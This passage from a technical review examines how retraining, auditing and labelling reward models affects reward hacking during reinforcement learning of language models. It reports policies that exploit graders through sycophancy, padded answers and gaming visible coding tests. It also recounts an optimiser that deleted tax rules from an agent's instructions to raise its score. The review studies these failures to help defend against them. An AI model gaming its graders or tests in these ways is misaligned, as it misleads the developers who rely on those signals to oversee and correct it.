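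**How to combine reward models.** A developer could also use the old reward models alongside the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all rounds' models, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the weights gave no clear advantage over the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both improved substantially and, by the fourth round, came close to the results of keeping all the data. These two methods require running every old model on every answer.

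Restarting the policy from $\pi_0$ each round was the most robust choice, although it discards whatever the policy has usefully learned. Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. It improved in every round when it restarted from $\pi_0$ with the same rule for mixing data. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and finishing weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

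Retraining the grader is thus not enough to repair a policy that has already gone wrong. A better grader can only reinforce better answers that the policy still sometimes writes, and long training against the old grader had made the policy's answers less varied. The KL penalty didn't help, because Wolf and colleagues measured it from each round's starting point, so in later rounds it kept the policy close to the overoptimised version from the round before. An early saved copy of the policy is therefore almost as important to a developer as the new labels.

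It is natural to hope that enough rounds would produce a grader with nothing left to exploit. Wolf and colleagues describe this goal with a concept from the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A reward model with weights $\phi^*$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\left[\ell(x, y; \phi)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of answers from a policy trained against that same reward model. Retraining on those answers would leave the reward model unchanged. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point, but only if a small change in the reward model produces a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the most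 rewarding. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Repeated retraining may still converge, but there is no guarantee of it.

### More labels or newer answers

Refreshing the grader gives it more comparisons to learn from and also changes their source, since the new ones come from a policy that has already trained against an earlier grader. If only the number of comparisons mattered, a developer could label four times as many of the original policy's answers at the start and skip the repeated retraining.

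The settings with a constant amount of data suggest that the source of the answers matters too. In the fourth round, the reward model trained on the newest data used no more comparisons than the first-round model, but it did not lead to the same collapse. The policy started from $\pi_0$ in both cases, so the main difference was which answers the gold grader had labelled.

This evidence is limited because the setting that used only the newest data had four seeds, while the others had eight. Wolf and colleagues also did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have shown the effect of volume alone. Keeping all the data did beat the constant-size settings, so volume, or the variety that comes with it, helps somewhat. As a rough estimate, the scaling formula of Aouad and colleagues implies that going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons chosen in advance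 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 10%.

Bai and colleagues ran a more direct control with people as labellers. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their early data. They trained another on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the early data, from answers chosen by *rejection sampling* (generating several answers and keeping the ones that a reward model scores highest), and from refreshed policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, a result that extra data cannot explain.

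However, the control doesn't show that the answers must come from the *current* policy. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, and the two policies also trained on partly different prompts. Both experiments fit a broader explanation, that the grader needs labels for answers the old grader scores highly, whatever produced them. If that is right, a developer could get part of the benefit before training starts by labelling rejection-sampled answers from the original policy. But these answers wouldn't include exploits that appear only after the policy has changed a great deal.

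### A single refresh aimed at known exploits

A more recent experiment shows that a single targeted retraining may achieve little. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a 35-billion-parameter policy learned to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. During one run, a separate language model identified 20 habits that the reward model appeared to reward, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of these habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model.

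A policy trained against the new reward model also hacked it. Its score on an outside counselling benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, and most of the habits it developed differed from the earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues found the same substitution after masking a single pattern, whereas the repair here covered 20 habits. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not reveal any change in the reward model, since it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after.

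The way the researchers built the pairs may have limited the repair. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new pairs reinforced that model's other preferences, including any mistaken ones. New judgements from psychologists could have corrected some of those mistakes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against patching a list of exploits once, but weaker evidence against repeatedly retraining the reward model on independent labels.

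### How a grader goes out of date

Singh and colleagues measured how much worse a grader performs when it isn't retrained as the answers it grades change. They sorted nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained judges on answers from one group or the other to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. They did this for every combination of three base models and three training recipes, which gave nine comparisons.

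All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop alone does not prove that the judges were out of date, since stronger models' mistakes might simply be harder to spot. A better measure holds the test fixed:

$$\text{refresh advantage} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

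Here $J_{\text{strong}}$ and $J_{\text{weak}}$ are judges trained on answers from the stronger and weaker models, and both are tested on the same answers from the stronger models. The advantage was positive in all nine comparisons, from 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges work best on the kind of answers they were trained on. Difficulty cannot fully explain the advantage, because eight of the nine judges trained on stronger answers also did worse on weaker answers than on stronger ones.

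Retraining from scratch was often unnecessary. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weaker answers and trained them further on stronger ones. On the stronger answers, two of the three updated judges came within a percentage point of judges trained only on those answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

In 17 of 18 tests, judges were less accurate on prompts they had not trained on than on new answers to prompts they had, by up to 10.2 points. A developer should therefore retrain the grader on answers to the prompts that the policy will train on, and keep other prompts for the hidden check.

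None of the models in this experiment had trained against the judges. Their answers changed because the models were better, whereas a policy in training shifts towards whatever its grader overrates. Judges could easily lose more accuracy during policy training than Singh and colleagues measured.

### Choosing when to refresh

A fixed schedule is the simplest way to time refreshes. Wolf and colleagues refreshed after every 6,000 policy steps. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, keeping the other fixed each time. *Cooper* instead updates the reward model at every iteration. For each problem, it pairs an answer that a rule has confirmed as correct with a wrong answer written by an assistant model. The correct answers come from the current policy but the wrong ones don't, so this method may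 never train the reward model on the exploit that the policy is using.

Frequent correction worked in the counselling experiment, where the single refresh had failed. The researchers kept the reward model's weights fixed and checked for new habits every five steps, adding at most one penalty each time. Late in training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. Replies that opened with "Okay" became more common in both runs. They reached about 60% without penalties, but in the other run a penalty specifically for this opening stopped the increase. Checking at intervals of weeks or thousands of steps would have caught the habit much later.

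The alternative is to refresh the grader when a measurement shows that this is needed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *PromptOps*, although they rewrote an LLM judge's prompt instead of retraining its weights. The judge scored a stream of 500 chatbot turns, and the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after turn 214. The scheduled version revised the prompt at six fixed points. The triggered version revised it whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns exceeded a threshold. Seven of the eight triggered settings matched or beat the schedule. The most responsive setting, with a short window and a low threshold, cut the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 with one rewriting method and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another, but it revised the prompt more often.

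Updating on recent data alone can also backfire. Just before the change, one repeatedly revised prompt had 58% lower error than the original, which Kleinkop and colleagues had kept unchanged for comparison. Just after the change, its error was 12% higher than the original's. The revised prompt had probably become specialised to the earlier stream, which is another reason to keep old data in the mixture. The whole comparison assumed that a correct score for every turn arrived immediately, and the stream did not adapt to the judge as a policy would.

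In policy training, the best available trigger for retraining the grader is a rise in its false-positive rate on the hidden check, but measuring that rate requires a steady supply of trustworthy labels. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses a signal that needs no labels. It trains a policy together with a second model that writes the grading criteria, and switches to improving the criteria when rewards stay saturated, so that competing answers get nearly the same score. It switches back when the criteria stop improving. Saturation is a good sign that the policy has stopped learning from the grader, but a late sign of reward hacking. While an exploit is spreading, some answers in a group use it and others don't, so their scores differ until nearly all of them use it.

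Whatever the timing, a developer should test a new grader before using it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews its grading criteria and scoring rules every five steps and includes such a test. The test runs the current version and several candidates on the same recent answers. A candidate replaces the current version only if it corrects the failures it targets, preserves the rewards for sound answers and still distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. The same test would work for a grader with retrained weights, and would catch an update that fixes one flaw but damages something else.

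### Searching for exploits ahead of the policy

Refreshing normally reacts to exploits that the policy has already found. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train an adversary to find them first, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. A policy called the Hacker looks for answers that a frozen reward model overrates, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise them. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, $h$, the numbers in its last layer before the score, and outputs the probability $A(h)$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

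$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(h)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{Hacker} \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

so it earns most from answers that score highly and also get past the Auditor. The KL term keeps its text from turning into gibberish.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are the preferred answers in the original human comparisons, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against measures specific to each task. For its bad examples, the method uses a rule instead of new labels. It computes

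$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the human-preferred answer to the same prompt. $C$ compares two directions in the space of activations, both starting from the rejected answer. One leads to the preferred answer and the other to the Hacker's. A high $S$ means that the answer beat the preferred one on score but differed from the rejected answer in another way than the preferred one did. The rule could mislabel an excellent answer of an unusual kind.

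The timing of the Auditor's updates resembles a triggered refresh. After a warm-up of 200 steps, the Auditor learns only when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent answers exceeds a threshold, which means the Hacker is fooling it. Its training also draws on a store of up to 1,000 old answers that had fooled it. Cutting the store to 250 raised the later rate of cheating on coding tasks from 18% to 25%, in line with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old data helps.

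In a second stage, an ordinary policy trains against the product $R(x,y) \cdot A(h)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. An answer that the Auditor scores low loses most of its reward, provided that $R(x,y)$ is positive. Beigi and colleagues tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three known kinds of hacking: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming the visible tests in coding tasks. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and used it without the Auditor, which amounts to a single refresh on exploits found in advance. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of these models.

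| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Test gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

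Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers removed much of the hacking but made the answers somewhat less helpful. The Auditor removed more and kept nearly all the helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the Auditor monitoring every answer throughout training, and call the retrained reward model a one-time fix. This is doubtful, because the retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor's weights are also frozen in the second stage. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from its many rounds of training against an adapting opponent and from its access to the activations. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. The comparison does not show how a reward model would do after being retrained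 several times.

The search covers only the kinds of exploit the Hacker finds. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, so some of what it learned also applied to padding. But it lowered test gaming only from 61% to 48%, compared with 20% for an Auditor trained on coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit a reward model that changes during training. The Auditor learns to read one version of the reward model's activations, and new weights would change what those activations mean, so a developer who updated the reward model would probably have to retrain the Auditor each time.

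## Who labels the data for retraining

Each retraining needs a labeller to decide which of the policy's new answers are good. Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model, Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers, and Beigi and colleagues replaced new labels with a rule. Retraining passes the labeller's mistakes on to the grader, so if an exploit also fools the labeller, the grader learns to score it as good.

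### The labeller sets a ceiling

This argument rests on three premises.

1. Retraining moves the grader's scores towards the labels, whether or not the labels are right.
2. The new answers come from a policy that trained against the old grader, so they contain many faults that the old grader missed.
3. The labeller misses some of these faults as well.

It follows that retraining removes only the exploits that the labeller recognises, and may strengthen the others.

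For pairs of answers, the first premise has an exact form. Suppose the labeller prefers an answer with some fault to a sound answer with probability $w$. The usual training loss for reward models is lowest when the grader's implied probability also equals $w$, which requires

$$R(\text{faulty}) - R(\text{sound}) = \log\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The grader therefore scores the faulty answer lower only if $w$ is below one half. Some invented values of $w$ illustrate this for different faults.

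Any labeller can easily tell that a lone punctuation mark does not answer a maths question. If the labeller accidentally picks it over a sound answer 2% of the time, retraining pushes the punctuation mark's score 3.9 points below the sound answer's.

The error in the school arithmetic answer of 31 takes effort to catch, because only the last sum is wrong. A labeller that checks the sum four times in five, and guesses the rest of the time, has $w = 0.1$ and produces a gap of 2.2 points. A labeller that never checks has $w = 0.5$, so no number of labelled pairs will teach the grader to prefer 41.

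Other faults are invisible to the labeller, such as a reference to an invented study when the labeller cannot look it up. If the reference makes the answer convincing enough that the labeller prefers it 70% of the time, retraining raises the faulty answer's score 0.85 points above the sound one's, and collecting more labels only reinforces the error.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that automatically rewrite prompts, describes an LLM judge that gave four out of five to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the error-handling code but wrongly counted it as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would not have helped.

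The ceiling applies to systematic mistakes. A labeller that errs at random 40% of the time still orders most pairs correctly, so a grader trained on enough pairs can become more reliable than any single label. A grader may also generalise from faults the labeller recognises to related faults the labeller misses. Neither effect helps when the labeller consistently prefers answers that contain the fault.

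### People and stronger models

The best argument for human labels is that developers usually want to satisfy human judgement. People also notice faults that models miss. In Wahi's code benchmark, one backend service never released the memory it used. The judge rated its robustness four out of five, and a human expert rated it one. But a model in training can also exploit human preferences. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists an authoritative tone and neat formatting among the surface features that reward models learn from those preferences.

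Software can also record human decisions wrongly when it converts them into training data. In one of Wahi's systems, a conversion program marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a specific metadata field was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. An AI agent then lost marks for correctly flagging a missing tax clause, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to raise its score.

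A stronger model can label far more answers than people can, and on some tasks it agrees with human labels about as well as people agree with each other. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a set of technical questions, kappa was 0.62 between the best model judge and people, and 0.56 among people. On a broader set of instructions, the best model reached 0.75, well below the 0.92 among people.

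Stronger models are also less biased, but they still have biases. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters changed its preference in 32% of cases. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still did so in 14.7%. A developer can cancel this bias by labelling each pair in both orders, but the policy can exploit any bias that the developer hasn't thought to test for.

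Asking one model for several votes adds little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar result for essay scoring, where averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

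### Rules and answer checkers

A program that compares final answers takes little compute and isn't affected by persuasive writing, but it can make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Cooper* tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares mathematical answers, on 1,098 labelled solutions. When the program accepted a solution, it was right 96% of the time. But it accepted only 63% of correct solutions, because it often fails to extract answers in unusual formats, and 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct.

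*Cooper* takes only its correct examples from the policy, picking one at random from the answers the program accepts among 16 attempts. Many of the answers the program rejects are also correct, so an assistant model makes the incorrect example by rewriting the accepted answer, and tries again if the program still accepts the result. The method skips any problem without a valid pair.

The experiment used 10,000 maths problems and two small policies. The table gives their average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

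| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. For the Qwen policy, *Cooper* reports averages of 38.9% with the fixed reward model and 54.9% before training, which don't match the scores it lists. By either set of figures, training against the fixed reward model greatly reduced accuracy. Around step 120, rewards from the fixed model jumped to nearly 1.0 while test accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

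The updates barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test, which was 89.4% for the fixed version and stayed within half a point of 89.7% for the updated one. The two versions presumably differed in how they scored the unusual answers that the policy was learning to write. It is less clear why training on rewritten wrong answers, instead of the policy's own exploits, was enough to correct those scores.

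Cooper is strong evidence that frequent updates with reliable labels can prevent a collapse, but much weaker evidence that a developer with a good answer checker needs a reward model. Using Math-Verify directly as the reward gave nearly the same accuracy. Math-Verify also checks only the final answer, so it labels a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if its answer matches the reference.

### Labels from the model in training

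The policy or grader can also label its own data. These labels need no outside source and are always available for the newest answers. But a model that has misjudged an answer may label it wrongly too.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about school maths. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed near 20%. A control used the same algorithm and data but labelled answers by whether they exactly matched the known answers. In the control, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's verdicts were not inflated.

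*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies self-rewarding training over several rounds. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other. The model uses the same weights to write and score answers, so every update also changes the judge that labels the next round's data.

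In the main experiments, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer requests safely, with GPT-5 providing reference verdicts. Zhu and colleagues measured the judge's *fidelity*,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\right],$$

where $r$ is the model's own verdict on an answer from its current policy and $o$ is the reference verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of current answers on which they agree.

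Zhu and colleagues compared a changing judge with a frozen one to find out how much harm came from the changes. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels in the first round only, and gave both versions of the experiment the same first update. After that, one version used the current model as judge and the other kept a copy of the original. In both versions, the policy kept training and writing new answers. The table shows how the share of answers that GPT-5 approved changed between the first and third rounds, in percentage points.

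| Fidelity of first-round labels | Changing judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The changing judge did worse at every level in the table because it carried the damage from one bad batch of labels into later rounds. Freezing the judge largely stopped the damage from growing, but did not undo what the first update had caused.

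The same happened when Zhu and colleagues kept the labels unchanged and selected training prompts on which the model's verdicts often disagreed with GPT-5's. Performance fell 2.5 points in the first round with either judge. Over the next two rounds, it fell another 12.9 points with the changing judge and rose 0.3 points with the frozen one.

With ordinary prompts and uncorrupted labels, however, the changing judge did slightly better than the frozen judge. Its initial fidelity was 84.8%, and the policy's approval rate rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, compared with about 91.5% for the frozen judge. The fidelity needed for improvement depends on the model and the task. With a three-billion-parameter model that started at 71.8% fidelity, approval fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any deliberate interference.

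Zhu and colleagues explain the spread of errors through the shared weights. If $L_F$ is a loss that measures poor judging and $g$ is the gradient used to train the answers, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the judging loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_F,\, g \rangle.$$

With accurate labels, the policy and judge gradients tend to point the same way, so answers and judging improve together. Corrupted labels can make the inner product of the gradients negative, and then the update that trains the policy makes the judge worse. The proof covers only a single step, but it fits the pattern over three rounds.

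In an ordinary refresh, by contrast, the developer retrains a separate grader on labels from elsewhere. The frozen-judge result is therefore an argument against letting policy training alter the source of the labels, but it has little bearing on retraining a grader with independent labels.

### A changing judge that did better

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *J-Zero*, also using labels from inside the training loop. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks meant to be hard, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. A separate reward model scores the answers and is retrained each round.

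The labels depend on how the models produced each answer, not on the reward model's score. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

With a four-billion-parameter Solver, retraining the judge beat freezing it by 1.7 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 4.4 points on open-ended ones. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the frozen judge losing its ability to tell good answers from bad. They chose each method's final checkpoint by its benchmark scores, so all the results may be somewhat optimistic.

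Many of the labels were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in the training, agreed with 87.9% of the Solver–Challenger labels at first and about 66% later. Its agreement with the subtask labels rose instead. It was only 21.1% in the first round, because the Solver was still poor at subtasks, but reached 70–80% near the end.

The contrast with Zhu and colleagues' results suggests that retraining a grader is safe only if its own mistakes don't determine its next labels. The two experiments also differ in whether the policy and judge share weights, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference matters more.

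### Too few labels

Good labels can still mislead if there are too few of them. Wahi adjusted an LLM judge to match senior engineers' quality scores for 15 code directories. The judge reached 80% exact agreement on those 15, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Part of the gap could be chance. Even if nobody had tuned the judge on those 15 repositories, 12 matches would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 55% to 93%. The labeller also changed, since a model tuned to imitate the engineers had scored the other 39 repositories. Wahi revised the judge's prompt, not its weights. Retraining adjusts far more parameters, so a grader retrained on a handful of examples could overfit at least as badly.

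### What a score means after a refresh

Replacing a grader changes the scale on which the developer has been measuring progress. Suppose the old grader $R_1$ gave the old policy $\pi_1$ an average score of 0.62, and the new grader $R_2$ gives the new policy $\pi_2$ 0.70. The difference has two parts:

$$R_2(\pi_2) - R_1(\pi_1) = \big[R_2(\pi_2) - R_2(\pi_1)\big] + \big[R_2(\pi_1) - R_1(\pi_1)\big].$$

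When the policy and the grader have both changed, the developer can separate the two effects by having the new grader score the old policy's saved answers. For example, the old policy might have scored 0.62 with the old grader, while the new policy scores 0.70 with the new one. If the new grader gives the old answers 0.74, the change of grader added 0.12 and hid a drop of 0.04 in the policy's performance on the new scale.

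Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how much scores change between model versions by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. One new version was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. These were new releases of general models, so retraining a grader on a policy's outputs could have smaller or larger effects.

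With GRPO, if a new grader raises every score by the same amount, the reward curve jumps but the advantages stay the same, so training is unaffected. If the new grader ranks answers differently, training reinforces different answers, and no conversion formula can recover the old ranking. If it gives nearly every answer the same score, the policy stops learning.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. A smaller check can also be useful. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a monitor using 20 essays detected four of five shifts between versions. The examples need to resemble the answers the grader will score. One of Zhang and Yang's new judges was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially constructed examples but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

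Rescoring old answers puts both policies on one scale, but it still uses the grader that the new policy trained against. Held-out problems do not solve this if the same grader grades them, as Wang's runs showed. Measuring progress requires a fixed set of problems, graded the same way each time by a grader that plays no part in training.

### Outside labels and held-out checks

Supporters of refreshing can reply that most of these failures are avoidable. Exact-match labels removed the inflation in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, and Cooper's updates prevented a collapse. A developer who cannot afford outside labels for all the training data can still monitor the grader with a small sample. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 32 outside labels per checkpoint gave an average fidelity estimate of 90.5% for a healthy run and 73.3% for a damaged one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3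 points. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell below two points.

A held-out set can reveal overfitting too, if it is large enough. Wahi split a suite of 100 contract cases into 81 for optimisation and 19 for checking. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the optimisation cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. In smaller suites with four to eight held-out cases, a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points, so the check could detect only large failures.

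The reply is convincing when an available labeller can recognise the fault. But if the same model labels the training data and marks the final test, an exploit that fools it will raise both the training score and the test score. The gold grader that rewarded fake refusals would have been a poor source of training labels for this reason. A developer who uses a stronger model for most of the labels should therefore have people or an answer checker mark the test and examine the answers that the model rates most highly.

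## Giving a fixed grader more time to think

A developer who can't get good labels for the policy's newest answers can still give the grader more computation for each verdict. Any improvement then has to come from better use of what the grader's weights already contain.

Most of the graders in this section went through special training to reason well, but that training ends before the policy starts learning.

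### Ways to use more computation

The simplest way to give a grader more time is to let it reason longer. Wang's judges answered in a single token, but a judge can also write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it gives a score. Some models have a setting for this, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to switch gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to medium reasoning effort. The graders in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) learned through reinforcement learning to reason before scoring, and they use extra computation on questions where the right score is not obvious.

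A developer can also have the judge write *principles*, the standards that a good answer to this particular question should meet, and then a *critique* that measures the answer against them. In one example from *RM-R1* (2025), the judge compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It first gave accuracy a weight of 40%, more than completeness, clarity or helpfulness, and then marked one answer down for listing symptoms that are not typical of the disease. Another judge, which had never seen worked examples of good reasoning, preferred that answer because it was comprehensive and well organised. For reasoning tasks, the *RM-R1* judges solve the problem themselves before grading.

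The remaining option is to run the judge several times on the same answer and add up the scores. This helps only if the scores vary between runs, so it does nothing for an ordinary reward model, which gives an answer the same score every time. Adding scores averages out random errors and produces a finer scale. For example, two answers might both get 7 out of 10 from a single run but total 57 and 61 over eight runs, a difference GRPO can use.

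The gains from voting are usually modest. *Aletheia* (2026) trained judges to recognise correct programs and tested them on a set of correct and buggy code. Using eight samples instead of one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points, and using two made almost no difference. One explanation it offers is that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of reasoning the judges produced, so further samples added little.

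### DeepSeek's generalist reward model

A grader can learn to make better use of repeated samples. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter grader from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The grader writes its own principles and critiques, then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

The DeepSeek team first tested whether principles help. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles for a set of difficult comparisons between chatbot answers, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the team kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, the open Google model on which the team built its grader, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The gains from filtering may be overstated, since the filter used the known answers. Still, the results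 suggested that choosing good principles was a skill worth training, and the team trained its grader to do so in two stages.

1. The model writes several sets of principles, critiques and scores for questions where the best answer is known. The developers discard every attempt that picks the wrong answer. They also drop questions on which every attempt succeeds, because these are too easy. The model then learns to imitate the remaining attempts. For questions it rarely gets right, it can receive the correct choice as a hint, although its critiques then sometimes take shortcuts.
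2. The model continues with GRPO. Each attempt earns +1 if it scores the best answer above all the others and −1 if it does not. A strong KL penalty keeps the output in the right format and discourages severe biases.

The team also trained a second model to predict whether a critique had led to a correct verdict. When the grader produces many verdicts, this *meta reward model* discards the half it rates lowest, and the grader's final score is the sum of the rest. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of comparisons. The ordinary judge uses the same base model.

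| Grader | 1 verdict | 8 verdicts | 32 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 67.0% | 67.6% | not reported |
| DeepSeek's grader | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek's grader with the meta reward model | not applicable | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Extra verdicts helped the trained grader far more than the ordinary judge, and most of the benefit came from the first eight. But the gain looks larger than it is, because voting requires some randomness in the grader's writing, and that randomness makes the single verdict used as the baseline less accurate. When the grader always chose its most likely next token, one verdict was 69.9% accurate. Using 32 votes was 1.1 points better than that, and the meta reward model added another 1.8.

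On one benchmark, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter grader roughly matched one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter version, so repeated sampling can replace some model size. But longer reasoning was not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1, known for its long reasoning, did worse on a 300-question sample than a smaller model that had completed only the first training stage.

The grader was also weaker on answers that are objectively right or wrong. With 32 votes and the meta reward model, it reached 63.2% on those comparisons. An ordinary reward model that the team trained from the same base reached 66.7% in a single pass.

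All of these tests used stored answers, and the team left policy training to future work. Huang and colleagues found a mismatch between a judge's accuracy and its value as a reward, and the same could be true of these graders.

### Training policies against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the gold grader provides the main evidence on what happens when a policy trains against a judge that reasons. At its high effort setting, the gold grader scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The answers came from a public collection written by many models, and none came from the policies trained later.

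Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges from Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold grader's score directly. The reasoning judges went up to eight billion parameters and learned in two steps. They first imitated the gold grader's written reasoning along with its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

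$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold grader's score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's, with −1 for unusable output. A judge that is two points out still earns 0.95. In practice, this second step mainly taught the judges to finish their verdicts properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

The three policies were the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward was the judge's expected score, so if the judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9, the reward was 8.4. At intervals, the training judge and the gold grader scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

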